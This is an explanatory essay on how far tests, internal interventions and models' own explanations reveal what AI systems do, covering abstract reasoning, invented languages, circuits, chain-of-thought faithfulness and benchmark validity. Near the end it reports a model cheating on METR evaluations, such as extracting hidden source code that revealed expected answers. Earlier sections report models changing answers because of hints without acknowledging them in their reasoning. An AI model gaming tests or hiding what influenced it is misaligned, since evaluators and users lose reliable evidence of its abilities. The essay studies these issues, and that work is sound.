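### Asking for the rule

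When the questions in a test can't distinguish the intended procedure from a shortcut, testers can ask the system for more than the answer. Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues did this in a 2025 paper, *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, using puzzles from a collection called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The researchers asked the models to state the rule in words as well as produce the finished grid.

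Suppose that in every example the tallest shape stays and the others disappear, and the tallest shape happens to be red. "Keep the tallest shape" and "keep the red shape" both fit the examples. If the tallest shape in the new grid is also red, both rules give the right answer, so someone who marks only the grid can't tell which rule the system used.

When the models received the grids as text, some of them produced correct grids about as often as people did. But the rules they stated captured the intended idea less often than people's, and often relied on superficial features. When the models received the grids as images, they got far fewer right, though they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Marking only the grids would therefore overstate how well the models found the intended rules from text and understate how well they found them from images.

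A stated rule needn't be the one that produced the answer, as Claude's description of how it added 36 and 59 showed. Testers can still use it to predict what the system should do on other grids. If the stated rule is "keep the red shape" and the model then keeps a tall blue one on the next grid, it was not following that rule.

### Languages that nobody speaks

The shortcuts in these examples were specific enough to test one at a time. Some critics of language models make a broader claim. They call the models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, and often mean that the models only recombine familiar patterns of words. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested a strong version of this claim with invented languages in which the right output would look nothing like ordinary text. The prompts described the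 rules of each language in English but gave no examples of it.

For each task, they collected 50 outputs from each of five set-ups: GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, Qwen with written reasoning, and Qwen without it.

One task involved pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as "qw". If a model used many of them after reading about them, it might simply be repeating parts of the prompt. To check this, the researchers compared ordinary stories, written with and without a list of rare pairs in the prompt, with stories in a language built from the pairs. In GPT-4o's typical ordinary story, none of the letter pairs came from the list when the prompt left it out, and 0.2% did when the prompt included it. In the invented language, 57% did. Seeing the list had some effect, but far too little to explain the 57%. Llama's results were much weaker, and the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish its stories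 in the invented language from its ordinary stories with the list in the prompt.

Another task required translation between two invented systems of tense endings. In the first, "-qw" marks the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A model that copies "-qw" from the first system into the second turns the past into the future. In all, about 15 such requirements covered word order, family relationships and other matters. Every set-up came closer to the correct translation than random strings did.

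Random strings are a weak baseline, though, and a model could have gained some similarity by copying fragments of the prompt. A harder translation task prevented this by requiring numbers and punctuation marks that didn't occur in the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with written reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, and a few of its translations matched exactly. GPT-4o came next with a median of 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

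The exact matches are the strongest result, since it is hard to see how habits about which words and letters usually go together could produce them. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers, and found only one, which appeared in unrelated contexts. Their argument requires only some successes like these, so the many failures don't undermine it.

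How much the experiment refutes depends on what counts as a pattern. Zimmerman and colleagues say that if patterns can be as abstract as one likes, everything the models did was pattern matching. The experiment is evidence against a claim about superficial patterns, but if a critic drops the word "superficial", no output in the experiment could contradict the claim. Zimmerman and colleagues also accept that success doesn't show how a model carries out the instructions.

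### Failures that come from the test

A failure can mislead a tester just as a success can. In a test of nested grammar, a language model is given the start of a sentence, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets", and has to choose between "hold" and "holds". The right verb is "holds", because it goes with "man", but the plural nouns on either side of "man" can lead the model to choose "hold". Lakretz and colleagues found that people made fewer errors than models on the hardest sentences of this kind, and even GPT-3 later did no better than chance on them.

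In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen objected to this comparison because only the people had any preparation, which included 40 practice trials. Models learn from all sorts of internet writing, including careless posts and jokes about bad grammar, so a prompt without context gives a model little indication that it should continue a sentence correctly.

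In one test, a model called Chinchilla was given two short, correct sentences as examples before each question. These were simpler than the test sentences and shared none of their nouns or verbs. With no examples, Chinchilla had done worse than chance in two of the hardest conditions. With two examples, it made fewer errors than people in every condition, and with eight, its error rate stayed below 10%. A model a tenth of the size also made fewer errors than people.

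Chinchilla also did much better than people on the hardest sentences when none of the examples contained a nested clause. This suggests that the examples mainly made it clear that the task called for correct sentences, rather than teaching Chinchilla grammar it had lacked.

Lampinen then looked again at the answers from the 55 people who had completed the original experiment. The first time they saw the hardest sentences after practice, they didn't seem to do better than chance. They showed signs of improving later, but each person had seen only five sentences of that type, too few to be sure. The comparison with the models is also imperfect because the people read Italian and the models read English.

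Chinchilla's errors also gave some evidence about how it chose the verb. Adding two phrases with plural nouns just before the verb raised its errors only a little, though it should have caused many more if the model relied mainly on the nearest nouns. Adding another plural noun at the start of the sentence, which made the nesting deeper, raised errors much more. Lampinen takes this to mean that the model gives more weight to a noun's place in the sentence's structure than to its distance from the verb. This rules out a simple distance rule, though several other procedures would probably produce the same pattern.

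Some failures remain when the test is fair. Firestone gives the example of the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but that could be because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. Researchers therefore raised Nim in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar. His failure is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack an ability for language than their failure to speak, because his vocal tract can't explain it.

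### Rivals that no test can separate

All these tests depend on someone thinking of a rival explanation and working out what it predicts. Pfungst's blinders could rule out the explanation that the horse worked alone, because a horse that needed to see the questioner would behave differently with its eyes covered. Nobody would have had a reason to use blinders without suspecting a visual signal. A system that passes every test so far may be using the intended procedure or a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

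Tests can usefully measure more than the answers, but what a measurement means depends on the system. A person usually takes longer over a procedure with more steps. A typical language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, whether the token completes an easy sum or a hard one. Its response time therefore depends largely on the length of the reply and how busy the company's computers are, so a slow reply is weak evidence that the question was hard for the model.

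New measurements can sometimes distinguish procedures that earlier measurements couldn't. Suppose two pupils both add in columns and take equally long, but one pictures the digits while the other says them under her breath. Their teacher could ask them to add while repeating a word aloud. If only the second pupil slows down, the teacher has found a difference that didn't show in their answers or usual times.

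She might also find no difference, and then try another distraction or harder sums. But if two procedures give the same answer to every possible question, and match in response times, errors and every other aspect of performance she can measure, she can't tell which one a pupil is using, whatever questions she asks.

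## What can looking inside a system, or asking it, settle?

Researchers can read and change every number in a neural network while it runs, whereas a teacher can't look inside two pupils who give the same answers, take the same time and make the same mistakes. Changing an internal state and observing how the output changes is called a causal intervention.

### Moving a state from one sum to another

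Suppose a researcher thinks that a network adds column by column, and that a certain group of its neurons stores the carried digit. She runs the network on 32 + 51, where nothing carries, and records the activity of that group. Then she runs it on 36 + 59. When the computation reaches the group, she replaces its activity with the recorded activity and lets the network finish.

If her hypothesis is right, the network will now answer 85 for 36 + 59, because it leaves out the carried 1. Moving the state in the other direction, from 36 + 59 into 32 + 51, should change the answer from 83 to 93. If the neurons don't affect the answer, the network will still give 95 and 83. If they store the finished answer instead of the carried digit, the two answers will swap.

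An exact prediction matters because almost any interference can change an output. If the researcher had scrambled the neurons and the network had output 412, she would have learned that the neurons affect the output but not what they do. Copying a state from one run into another is called an interchange intervention. Researchers usually repeat it on many pairs of inputs and count how often the network gives the output that the proposed procedure would give after the same swap.

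### Reading a state is not enough

Looking for correlations is easier. Researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to predict something like the carried digit from a network's internal states. If the probe succeeds, the states contain information about the carried digit, but the network may not use it.

If a dial on the engine house wall showed a steam engine's speed, its needle and the arms of Watt's governor would both rise when the engine sped up. Holding the needle still wouldn't affect the engine, but lifting the arms would close the valve and slow the engine down. Someone couldn't learn this difference just by observing that both rise with the engine's speed.

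Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar gap in a language model. They planted an error in the model's written reasoning and recorded whether the model ignored the error, corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer. Probes could predict with 75% accuracy which of the three happened. Accuracy had been 99.9% with an earlier set of labels, but those labels partly reflected the kind of error the researchers had planted. They then tried to change the model's behaviour by pushing its internal states in the directions the probes had found. Pushing in a single direction failed at every strength they tried, while using eight directions changed the model's behaviour in about a quarter of the cases in which it had followed the error.

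The probes may have picked up a by-product that the model doesn't use. But the model might use the information in a way that such a simple intervention doesn't affect, so a failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one.

Sometimes observation can't answer the question, however long it lasts. A paper by He and colleagues describes a small network in which the experimenter can't record two of the units. Each has a reliability score, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for a perfect unit. From recordings of the other units, the experimenter can work out only the product of the two scores. If the product is 0.32, the scores might be 0.8 and 0.4, or 0.64 and 0.5, and longer recordings won't show which. But if she can set one of the hidden units herself, the two cases give different results.

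### A small network with thousands of explanations

Even interventions may leave more than one explanation possible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this with networks small enough that they could check a huge number of possible explanations. The networks learned exclusive-or, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

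Their main example had two layers of three neurons between the inputs and the output. They tried the two strategies that researchers use to explain networks.

One strategy is to find the circuit, the subset of a network's components that carries out a given behaviour, and then work out what it does. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

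The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that could carry it out. For example, an algorithm can compute the exclusive-or of two switches by checking that at least one is up and that they aren't both up. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on the same network, using interchange interventions to check whether groups of neurons behaved like each algorithm's intermediate results. They found 159 ways of matching neurons to intermediate results that passed every intervention, and each algorithm had some of them.

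The interventions did rule out some explanations. In another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas for exclusive-or that their method allowed, and only four passed. Two of the four, "not both, and at least one" and "it is false that both or neither are up", are so similar that many people would call them the same procedure.

Some of the thousands of circuit interpretations also differ less than they seem to. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in this second network. One neuron in the circuit is most active when both switches are down, less active when one is up, and least active when both are up. Treating this neuron as a logic gate requires choosing a level of activity above which it counts as on. If that level is just below 0, the neuron is on unless both switches are up, and if it is 0.32, the neuron is on only when both are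 down. Half of the 24 interpretations use the first reading and half use the second. A description with three levels, one for each possible number of switches up, would cover both readings, but the method allows only two levels.

Other interpretations on the list differ only in what the last gate would do if both its inputs were off, which never happens when the network runs normally. Forcing both inputs off might show which interpretation is right.

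The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased each layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, though the reduction levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

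### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation may only need to predict what a network does and help people control it. An engineer who wants to stop a network from making mistakes with carrying might be able to learn which neurons to adjust from either of two explanations. She could then fix the network without knowing which one is right.

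This is a good reply for her purposes, as long as the explanations agree about every change she wants to make. Two explanations can predict the same answers in normal use but different answers after damage, as the clock and pizza procedures do when a network has only one circle left. The reply also doesn't help someone who wants to know which procedure the network uses, because the explanations disagree about that.

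Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different account. They are more hopeful about requiring that an explanation account for all of the network's states, and that interventions show that anything it leaves out doesn't matter.

This stricter requirement seems right for circuits. Each of the 85 circuits worked with the rest of the network removed, but this doesn't show that the complete network relied on any particular one. Similarly, if a hospital has three generators that could each keep the lights on, testing them one at a time won't show which one is running.

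Méloux and colleagues also suggest testing each explanation in several different ways, though they accept that more than one explanation may always remain. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

### When can an experiment establish a claim?

A researcher may only want to know whether a network has feedback, or whether a few of its components are enough for a task, without needing a complete explanation of the network. He et al. worked out when a limited number of experiments can establish claims like these.

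Two networks can behave alike even though their units are connected differently. In one, four noisy units send signals to one another in loops. In the other, the units form a chain, and each unit after the first copies the one before it, with some errors. The experimenter sets an input and reads the output two steps later. In both networks, the output matches the input about 58% of the time. Running more of these trials cannot distinguish the networks, because each input gives the same output probabilities in both.

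A longer experiment would distinguish the machines in Moore's theorem, but here repeating the same experiment forever would not help. The experimenter has to measure something else. If she records one of the units between the input and the output, she can expect odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

He and colleagues call a claim certified when an experiment supports it under a rule that limits the chance of announcing a false claim, for example to 5%. This is possible only if the experiment's results under the actual mechanism differ by at least some fixed amount from the results it would give under any mechanism that makes the claim false.

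Suppose, for example, that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone wants to certify that it favours heads. Ruling out a fair coin, the hardest alternative to exclude, takes at least about 150 tosses on average. If the coin lands heads only 51% of the time, it takes about 15,000 tosses, because the results are much closer to those of a fair coin.

For mechanisms, He and colleagues measure the difference with this formula:

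D = max over *w* of inf over θ′ of Σₐ *w*ₐ KL(*P*ₐ(θ) ‖ *P*ₐ(θ′))

θ is the actual mechanism, and θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false. Each *a* is something the experimenter can do, such as setting an input and recording a unit, and *w*ₐ is the share of trials she spends on it. *P*ₐ gives the probabilities of the possible results of *a*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much information an average trial gives in favour of θ over θ′, and is 0 if both predict the same results. "Inf" selects the alternative that is hardest to rule out, and "max" selects the best way to divide the trials.

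A claim can be certified exactly when D is greater than 0. Certifying it with an accepted chance of error α takes at least ln(1/α)/D trials on average. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, D is about 0.020. With α at 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3.0, which gives the 150 tosses. For the networks with and without loops, D is 0 if the experimenter can only set the input and read the output after two steps. D is positive if she can also record a unit in between.

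### Counting the parts that are enough

He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one digit at a time and keep an internal state as they go. The task was to classify the number of 1s so far as odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

The researchers then looked for the smallest group of units that carried this information. Suppose a network reads 101, which has an even number of 1s, and then 010. The total number of 1s is three, so the correct output is "odd". In a separate run, the network reads 100, which has an odd number of 1s. The researchers copy some of the units' states from the second run into the first, just before the network reads 010. If those units carry the information, the network should now output "even".

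They counted a group as sufficient if this worked more than 90% of the time. Each network had six units. The smallest sufficient group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one, although the networks' answers were equally accurate.

The researchers did something similar with seven language models of up to 7.6 billion connections. The components were attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the word that the model is processing. One task was to name a country's capital. The claims had the form "at most three heads are enough", where "enough" meant reaching a chosen success rate between 50% and 98%. For each claim, the researchers searched for promising sets of heads and estimated how well those sets worked. They then wrote down the claim and the number of interventions they expected to need, and tested the claim on fresh prompts.

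The researchers certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. They had used a pilot study to choose claims that were probably true, and all 223 were about how many heads would be enough, so the result doesn't show that nearly all claims about mechanisms can be certified. It also doesn't show that the three uncertified claims were false.

The procedure is still clearly better than estimating a success rate from a batch of prompts and treating the estimate as the truth. In six small language models, relying on an estimate from 100 prompts led to accepting false claims 38% of the time when the claims were off by half a percentage point, and using 2,000 prompts reduced this to 16%.

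In some cases, the researchers also ruled out every smaller set, which established the exact size of the circuit. Three models from the same family named capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but one needed two heads and the others needed three.

We can't infer which algorithm a model uses from the size of a circuit. Suppose researchers take the output of two attention heads from a prompt about Japan and transplant it into a prompt about France, and the model then ranks "Tokyo" above "Paris". Those heads may have retrieved the capital themselves or copied it from another part of the model. The intervention would succeed either way. A model that needs three heads might also use the same algorithm as one that needs two, with the information spread across more heads.

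The two units in a recurrent network may show where it stores "odd" or "even", but not how it updates that information when it reads the next digit. To test whether a system uses a particular algorithm, researchers have to propose the intermediate results it would compute, such as the carried digit in a sum, and intervene on those.

### Asking the model why it answered

Asking a model how it reached its answer would be much easier than looking inside it. Claude described adding by the column method when it had used two parallel paths, but a single mismatch doesn't show how often such accounts are wrong. Researchers can also study a model's "chain of thought", the steps it writes out before it answers.

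*CASE* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a causal chain in which the instruction affects the reasoning and the reasoning affects the answer. Reasoning is unfaithful if the instruction affects the answer by bypassing what the model wrote, or if the written reasoning has little influence on the answer. One can therefore ask whether a model mentions what influenced it, and whether the steps it wrote affected its answer.

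Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, investigated the first question by giving 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. Another said that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. (A few of these switches may have been chance, since a model that is unsure might have changed its answer anyway.)

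The hints stated in words changed 10,276 answers. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the 12 models. It was 79.4% for a hint presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key and 35.5% for the hint about an earlier conversation.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and then used three other models to judge the remaining cases, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor hint, Claude Sonnet 4's judgments gave 53.9% and the second method gave 97.3%. The results probably differ because a model can mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. The phrase search counts that mention as an acknowledgment, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended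 on it.

Young also searched for such words in the models' reasoning and in their final replies. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the replies. Young suggests the models suppress the information, but a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so this comparison doesn't establish suppression. It does show that someone who reads only the reply will often miss an influence that the reasoning mentions.

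An earlier experiment, reported in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), found lower rates. DeepSeek R1 mentioned the cue that had changed its answer in 0% to 59.4% of cases, depending on which of seven cues it received. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 0% to 6.7%. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek R1, but used different cues and judged the reasoning differently, so the higher figure isn't evidence that the model had become more faithful.

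### Changing what the model wrote

A model might mention every hint and still write down steps that played no part in its answer. Jia and Mu used the planted errors described earlier to test whether the steps affected the answer. They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue.

Gemma 2 9B, a model with about nine billion connections, followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The tests used different kinds of error, but this doesn't explain the pattern. When the researchers changed numbers or operations in the harder set's multi-step arithmetic, as they had in the school problems, the rate was 64.5%.

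Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning is "decorative" on easy tasks and matters more on hard ones, but "decorative" seems too strong. A pupil who finds "6 + 9 = 17" in her notes may realise it is wrong and still write 95, which doesn't show that her correct steps would have made no difference. The model could also still see the question and redo the calculation. Jia and Mu say they measured how far the written steps constrain what comes next, not whether those steps reflect the model's internal computation.

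In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) intervened on the internal states of two small models instead of their text. They gave the models puzzles with invented names and relationships. With ordinary names, a puzzle might say that Anna's teacher is Ben, Ben's neighbour is Clara and Dora's neighbour is Emil, and ask for the neighbour of Anna's teacher. The model writes "Ben" as its first step and then answers "Clara".

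The researchers also ran a version in which Anna's teacher was Dora. They then replaced the model's internal state for "Ben" in the original run with its state from the point where it wrote "Dora" in the new run. If the model uses that step to find the answer, it should now say "Emil". Checking for this specific answer is more informative than checking whether the answer changes at all.

In Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion connections, the answer changed to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases. Transplanting the same state to a random position did this in 11.3%. Even changing the state for the original fact in the puzzle worked in only 83%, so the written steps had nearly as much effect as this method could detect.

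Directly editing the written name changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning. They may be right, but after a text edit the model can read the new name, whereas a transplant at one layer leaves the old name in the text. The transplant may therefore understate the importance of the step.

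The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, depended less on its written steps as the puzzles got longer. The transplants' success rate fell from 68.4% with two steps to 29.7% with six. Text edits also worked less often on the longer puzzles, so a fault in the transplant method probably isn't the only reason for the fall.

This seems to conflict with Jia and Mu's finding that models follow their written reasoning more closely on harder tasks. But Jia and Mu counted any wrong answer the model reached by following the error, while Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane required one particular answer. A model that used the changed step and then made a later mistake could count as following its reasoning in Jia and Mu's experiment but not in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's.

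## What may be concluded from an AI system's scores?

People who rely on an AI system usually have to judge its abilities from a benchmark score. Few of them can transplant its internal states or edit its written reasoning.

Suppose a tester picks 1,000 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers at random, and a language model adds 930 of them correctly. A buyer might conclude that the model can usually add two-digit numbers when asked in the tester's format. She might conclude that it will also add them correctly when a customer mentions the numbers in a long email. Or she might conclude that it has a capacity for arithmetic, or for reasoning, that it uses in both cases.

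The claim about the tester's format needs the least evidence. Based on a test of 1,000 random sums, the model's success rate on all 8,100 is very probably between 91% and 95%. The buyer should check that the answer key is right and that the model didn't get its answers in a way she would disallow, such as reading them from a file. She doesn't need to know whether the model counts, recalls the answers or combines two estimates.

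The claim about emails needs more support, because small changes to a question can drastically shift a model's score. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem had this effect. The buyer could test the model on a random sample of real emails, which again requires no theory of how it works. Otherwise, she would have to know enough about its procedure to explain why the extra text won't interfere.

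Even a perfect record on emails wouldn't show that the system can reason. To show that, the buyer would have to say what she means by reasoning, find questions that a system without that ability would answer differently, and preferably intervene on the internal states she thinks are responsible. Researchers who do this kind of work tend to claim little. Zimmerman and colleagues, for instance, say that their experiment with invented languages wasn't meant to show that language models are general reasoners.

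Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Kearns complains that AI researchers mostly report scores as if they were capabilities. He points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, because they may want it to file their taxes, and not how it does on a particular benchmark. A test can be valid for one conclusion and not for another. The score of 93% on the 1,000 sums is a good measure of success on two-digit addition but probably a poor measure of mathematical reasoning.

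Kearns hopes that many flawed benchmarks can together give a good estimate of a capability, by the law of large numbers. This works for errors that differ from one benchmark to the next. If ten benchmarks are each wrong by about 5 points in random directions, their average will be wrong by only about 1.6. But if the questions from all ten were in the model's training data, and this raises every score by 5 points, the average will also be 5 points too high.

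### Why exams work better on people

A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and then lets her drive for decades on roads he has never seen. This is reasonable because he knows that learners practise on many different roads, can't memorise every situation in advance, and go wrong in familiar ways. He would know much less about a program that had passed the same test.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a formal argument. They treat a concept as a rule that sorts strings of text into valid and invalid. An interpretation is a function *f* that gives every relevant string a 1 or a 0, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. For addition, *f*\* gives 1 to "36 + 59 = 95" and 0 to "36 + 59 = 85".

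Suppose pupils use only three methods for two-digit sums. Some add correctly, some forget to carry, and some write the totals of the two columns side by side. All of them get 57 for 23 + 34, so a teacher can't use that question to tell them apart. For 36 + 59 they get 95, 85 and 815 respectively. A teacher who knew these were the only three methods could set 36 + 59 alone and conclude that any pupil who got it right was adding correctly.

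Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions like this a keystone. If F*ₕ* is the set of all interpretations that people have, then S is a keystone when the following holds for every *f* in F*ₕ*:

if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in S, then *f* = *f*\*

A language model may have an interpretation that no person has. It might accept "36 + 59 = 95" because that sum was common in its training data, but still get 37 + 58 wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has "potemkin understanding" (after Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only facades) if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but *f* differs from *f*\* somewhere else. So an exam for people is a valid test of models if models can misunderstand things only in the ways people do.

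*Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation* (2020) looks at combinations of wrong answers that many physics students choose. It reports that on an earlier test, some groups of wrong answers matched known misconceptions, while others came from the way the test grouped its questions. It also describes a rival view, that students' ideas are separate pieces that vary with the context. If that view is right, then even with people, a teacher can infer less from one correct answer about whether the next will be correct.

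The pupil who remembered that 36 + 59 makes 95 is also a problem for the theory, since he passes the keystone and may fail on everything else. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection. Students do memorise definitions and typical problems, and some of them pass exams that way. Teachers counter this by setting new questions, because a pupil can memorise only so much. Exams therefore depend on the limits of human memory at least as much as on the regularity of human mistakes, and a model trained on a large part of the internet has quite different limits.

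The definition of understanding is also peculiar, because it amounts to success under all conditions. A person who misjudges one string in a thousand doesn't have the correct interpretation, so strictly speaking she doesn't understand the concept, but a machine that looked up the right verdict on every string would understand it perfectly. A model's failure to meet this definition therefore doesn't yet show what is inside the model.

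### Defining a rhyme scheme and using it

In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone, because they would trust a person who could define a haiku to recognize one. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time.

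The models then had to use the concepts by saying whether an example fitted, producing an example that met certain conditions, or editing an example so that it did or didn't fit. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still got 40% of the production questions and 40% of the editing questions wrong on average. For the yes-or-no questions, Mancoridis and colleagues report a "potemkin rate" of 0.55, which is twice the error rate, so that a model that only guessed would get 1. The models got about 27.5% of those questions wrong.

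In one example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it then had to complete the third line of a short poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

The researchers say that no person would give this combination of answers. That claim may be too strong for the first two answers. Someone learning English might define the rhyme scheme perfectly and then think that "cough" rhymes with "though". But she wouldn't usually then say that the two words don't rhyme, so GPT-4o's three answers together are stranger than any two of them.

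The LessWrong post objects to the doubling because it makes the numbers look worse than they are, but then overcorrects by also halving the figures for production and editing, which the researchers hadn't doubled. Its more serious objection is that the experiment had no human comparison group. One task used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists had labelled the biases in them. We don't know how many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would agree with the experts about which of these posts commit it. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but we can't work out from examples how often people who can define a concept misapply it.

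They also checked whether a definition was too easy a keystone by requiring some correct yes-or-no answers as well. Models that passed this stricter test did only slightly better on ten further questions, which is some evidence against the objection. But if a model has to get all ten right, the standard is demanding, since a model with a 95% chance on each question would succeed only about 60% of the time.

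Another experiment tested whether models contradict themselves. A model produced either an example or a non-example of a concept, then said in a separate conversation which it was. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, with rates ranging from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In a further test, a model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded its own answers. The grades were wrong in about 31% of cases.

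Mancoridis and colleagues call that last figure a lower bound, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But a mismatch can come from either a bad answer or a bad grade. A model that independently got 19% of its answers and 19% of its grades wrong would produce about 31% mismatches, so the figure isn't a lower bound on how often models answer wrongly. According to the LessWrong post, o3-mini hardly ever contradicted itself about its own examples but had 33% mismatches on this test, a difference nobody seems to have explained.

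These experiments are most convincing as a warning against assuming that a model's score will hold under new conditions. Defining a rhyme scheme is good evidence that a person can use it, but it was weaker evidence for these models. Still, as Mancoridis and colleagues point out, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample of the same kind. The measured rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may do much better.

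*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the result alongside the "reversal curse". Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to infer that B is A, so a model may name a celebrity's parent correctly but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent's name. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that the models' understanding in use is real but uneven. This seems a better summary than Mancoridis and colleagues' word, "illusion", since the models got most of the questions right. It also suggests that researchers could write a better exam, with keystones designed for models, if they knew how models go wrong. Those keystones would include reversed questions.

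### One model, three time horizons

Mancoridis and colleagues knew which answers were correct. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had trouble determining which answers were correct when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software.

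METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, it estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was above 270 hours. When it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

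Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails one honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success and 75% if the tester leaves those attempts out. The same results therefore put the horizon below 20 hours on the first way of counting and above it on the other two.

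Which figure is right depends on what one wants to conclude. A company that needs working software should count cheating as failure, because the exploit doesn't produce any. For that purpose, 11.3 hours is the most relevant estimate, at least with METR's instructions. But it may underestimate what Sol could do if it kept to the rules, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. The figure above 270 hours includes an ability to find hidden answers, which is a real ability, but the time a person needs to write the software doesn't measure it.

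Leaving out the cheating attempts resembles Harding and Sharadin's proposal to discard outputs in which the model wasn't trying to do the task. In this case, it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The method also works only if the remaining tasks are typical, and a model might cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. METR adds that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, and it didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

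### One model, two scores

People disagreed more about which system had succeeded on ARC-AGI-3 than about what counted as success. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. A language model needs a harness to play them. The harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can still see from earlier turns.

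In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

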